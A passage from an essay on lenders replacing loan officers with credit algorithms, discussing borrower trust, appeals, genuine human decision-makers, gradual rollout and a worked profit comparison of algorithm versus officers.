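A borrower may also accept an algorithm more readily if she can influence or challenge it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people who had to forecast students' test scores were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. These people used the model themselves and earned more if their forecasts were accurate, whereas a borrower wants a favourable decision and would raise her own score if the lender let her adjust it. The result would apply more directly to loan officers who work with the algorithm.

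A lender could offer borrowers a choice that does not affect their score, such as which day of the month they pay. The Chinese lender let borrowers change their due date with its approval, but Choi and colleagues did not test whether this affected repayment.

An appeal can correct errors in an applicant's credit file, and it gives the lender evidence about people it would otherwise refuse and learn nothing more about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that an applicant can tell a loan officer about such an error but may have no way to tell an automated system.

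It is less clear that a right to appeal would raise repayment. The people with most reason to appeal are those the lender has refused, and they have no loan to repay. The right could affect an approved borrower's repayment only if it made her feel that the lender had treated her fairly or let her challenge her interest rate. The textbook chapter argues that automation can leave people feeling that an institution does not respect them, but it reports no measurements of how they then behave.

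An appeals process also has to be usable. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. In the survey, 230 people appealed and had difficulties with the process, while 245 did not appeal. Some of those 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. A lender that publishes a right to appeal but ignores the appeals may lose more trust than it gains.

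### A person who really decides

The most direct remedy for a loss of trust is to have a person make the decision and tell borrowers so. The algorithm could still advise that person. The Dutch experiment in *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, with 7,839 borrowers, shows how this can work. The algorithm improved the choice of whom to call, a step borrowers did not see, while people still made the calls.

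Even brief human contact may be enough. *Personal Communication in a Fintech World*, an earlier version of Laudenbach and Siegel's study, reports that the late borrowers' conversations with bank agents typically lasted only a few minutes. Their effect nevertheless persisted. Borrowers who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway, but the result also held among hard-to-reach borrowers and when the researchers used differences in reachability unrelated to reliability. A lender could therefore let the algorithm decide, say so, and have an officer call each borrower to explain the loan. It is unknown whether a call at that stage would have the same effect, because the borrowers in the study were already behind on their payments.

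A sceptic could object that a human decider often just hides the algorithm. Suppose an officer has 30 seconds for each file and approves whatever the algorithm recommends. A letter saying "your loan officer has approved your application" is literally true, but it leads the borrower to believe that somebody considered her case. If she would feel deceived on learning what the officer did, the lender is still relying on secrecy and runs the same risk of exposure. In the EU, if the lender relies heavily on the score, such an officer may not change its legal duties either.

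This objection applies to officers who merely sign, but not to an officer who has the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. To test whether an officer is using her own judgment, the lender could add a few files with deliberately wrong recommendations to her work and count how many she catches, cancelling the resulting decisions before they reach an applicant. The share of recommendations she overrules is not a reliable test, because she may agree with the algorithm when it is right.

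Real discretion can improve decisions that software handles badly. The textbook chapter describes a home care assessment in which the assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. An official free to look beyond the form would have understood what the answer meant. But a loan officer with discretion can also overrule the algorithm when it is right, so the lender may have to give up some accuracy to keep a decision-maker whom borrowers can trust.

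A name alone probably will not be enough. Printing an unknown officer's name on an algorithm's letter would be misleading, and new borrowers might ignore it anyway, as they did in *A Personal Touch*.

### Introducing the algorithm slowly

Experiments on repeated contact give little support for the idea that borrowers will come to trust an algorithm if a lender phases it in. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' participants did not learn to cooperate with declared bots over 50 rounds, and people who had used ChatGPT before treated it no better in Dvorak and colleagues' games. Among the Chinese borrowers, a few days of AI calls made later payments less reliable. None of these studies tested a gradual introduction, but they suggest that familiarity alone does not create trust.

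The better reason to go slowly is to limit the damage. If the lender makes 1,000 loans through the algorithm in the first year instead of 10,000, and repayment falls to 70%, it loses 12,500 instead of 125,000. It could start with new borrowers, who have no relationship with an officer to lose. But the lender would learn little from their repayments about how existing customers would react, so it would need a separate trial before moving those customers to the algorithm.

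### When to leave the decision to the officers

If none of these remedies fully restores repayment, the lender has to weigh the algorithm's benefits against the repayments lost by using it. In the running example, 90% of the borrowers that officers select repay, which earns the lender 12.5 a loan. Suppose an officer's time costs 5 a loan, leaving 7.5, and the algorithm costs almost nothing to run. The algorithm is also better at choosing borrowers, and 94% of those it picks would repay if they thought an officer had decided.

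| Fall in repayment when borrowers know about the algorithm | Repayment under the algorithm | Profit on a loan | Officers' profit after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 points | 87% | 8.75 | 7.5 |
| 8 points | 86% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 points | 74% | −7.5 | 7.5 |

The algorithm is worth using if

fall in repayment < gain in accuracy + officer's cost per loan ÷ 125

Here the gain in accuracy is 4 percentage points, and an officer's time is worth another 4 because a loan is repaid at 125, so the lender can tolerate a fall of up to 8 points. If the algorithm also found enough good borrowers for 600 loans, where officers would have made 500, the lender could tolerate a fall of 9 points.

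Some algorithms bring no gain in accuracy to offset the fall. The textbook chapter distinguishes software that learns to copy people's past judgements from software that learns to predict outcomes. A model that copied the officers perfectly would choose the same borrowers, so the lender would gain only the saved wages and could tolerate a fall of only 4 points.

The lender should also compare the algorithm with officers who use it as an adviser. If the officers captured half of the algorithm's gain in accuracy and borrowers trusted them as before, 92% would repay and the lender would earn 10 a loan after wages. The algorithm alone would then be better only if repayment fell by less than 6 points. But borrowers may trust an advised officer slightly less, just as applicants in Goergen and colleagues' study still adjusted their answers somewhat when a human had the final say.

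The answer can differ between groups. In the earlier example, salaried borrowers repay equally well whoever decides, so the algorithm saves the lender an officer's wages. Self-employed borrowers' repayment rate falls from 85% to 70% under a known algorithm. On each loan to them, the lender earns 1.25 after wages with an officer but loses 12.5 with the algorithm. The lender should keep officers for the self-employed unless it can show that the algorithm selects them much more accurately.

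Choi and colleagues found a similar division in debt collection. After accounting for salaries, AI callers were less cost-effective than people for larger debts and about as cost-effective for small ones. The calculation left out the cost of recruiting, training and managing staff, which would have favoured the AI, and the cost of developing the software, which would have favoured people.

Harm to borrowers also matters, but the lender's profit calculation leaves it out. A borrower who defaults because she felt no obligation to a machine may still face late fees and a damaged credit record. A court or a benefits office has no profit to compare, so it would have to count such harms directly.

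The lender also has to decide whether to keep its loan officers before it knows how far repayment will fall. If it dismisses them when the algorithm goes live, it may need them back a year later, when their former customers no longer know them. It should keep enough officers to take over the loans again, and count their wages in the algorithm's cost until the first repayments are in.
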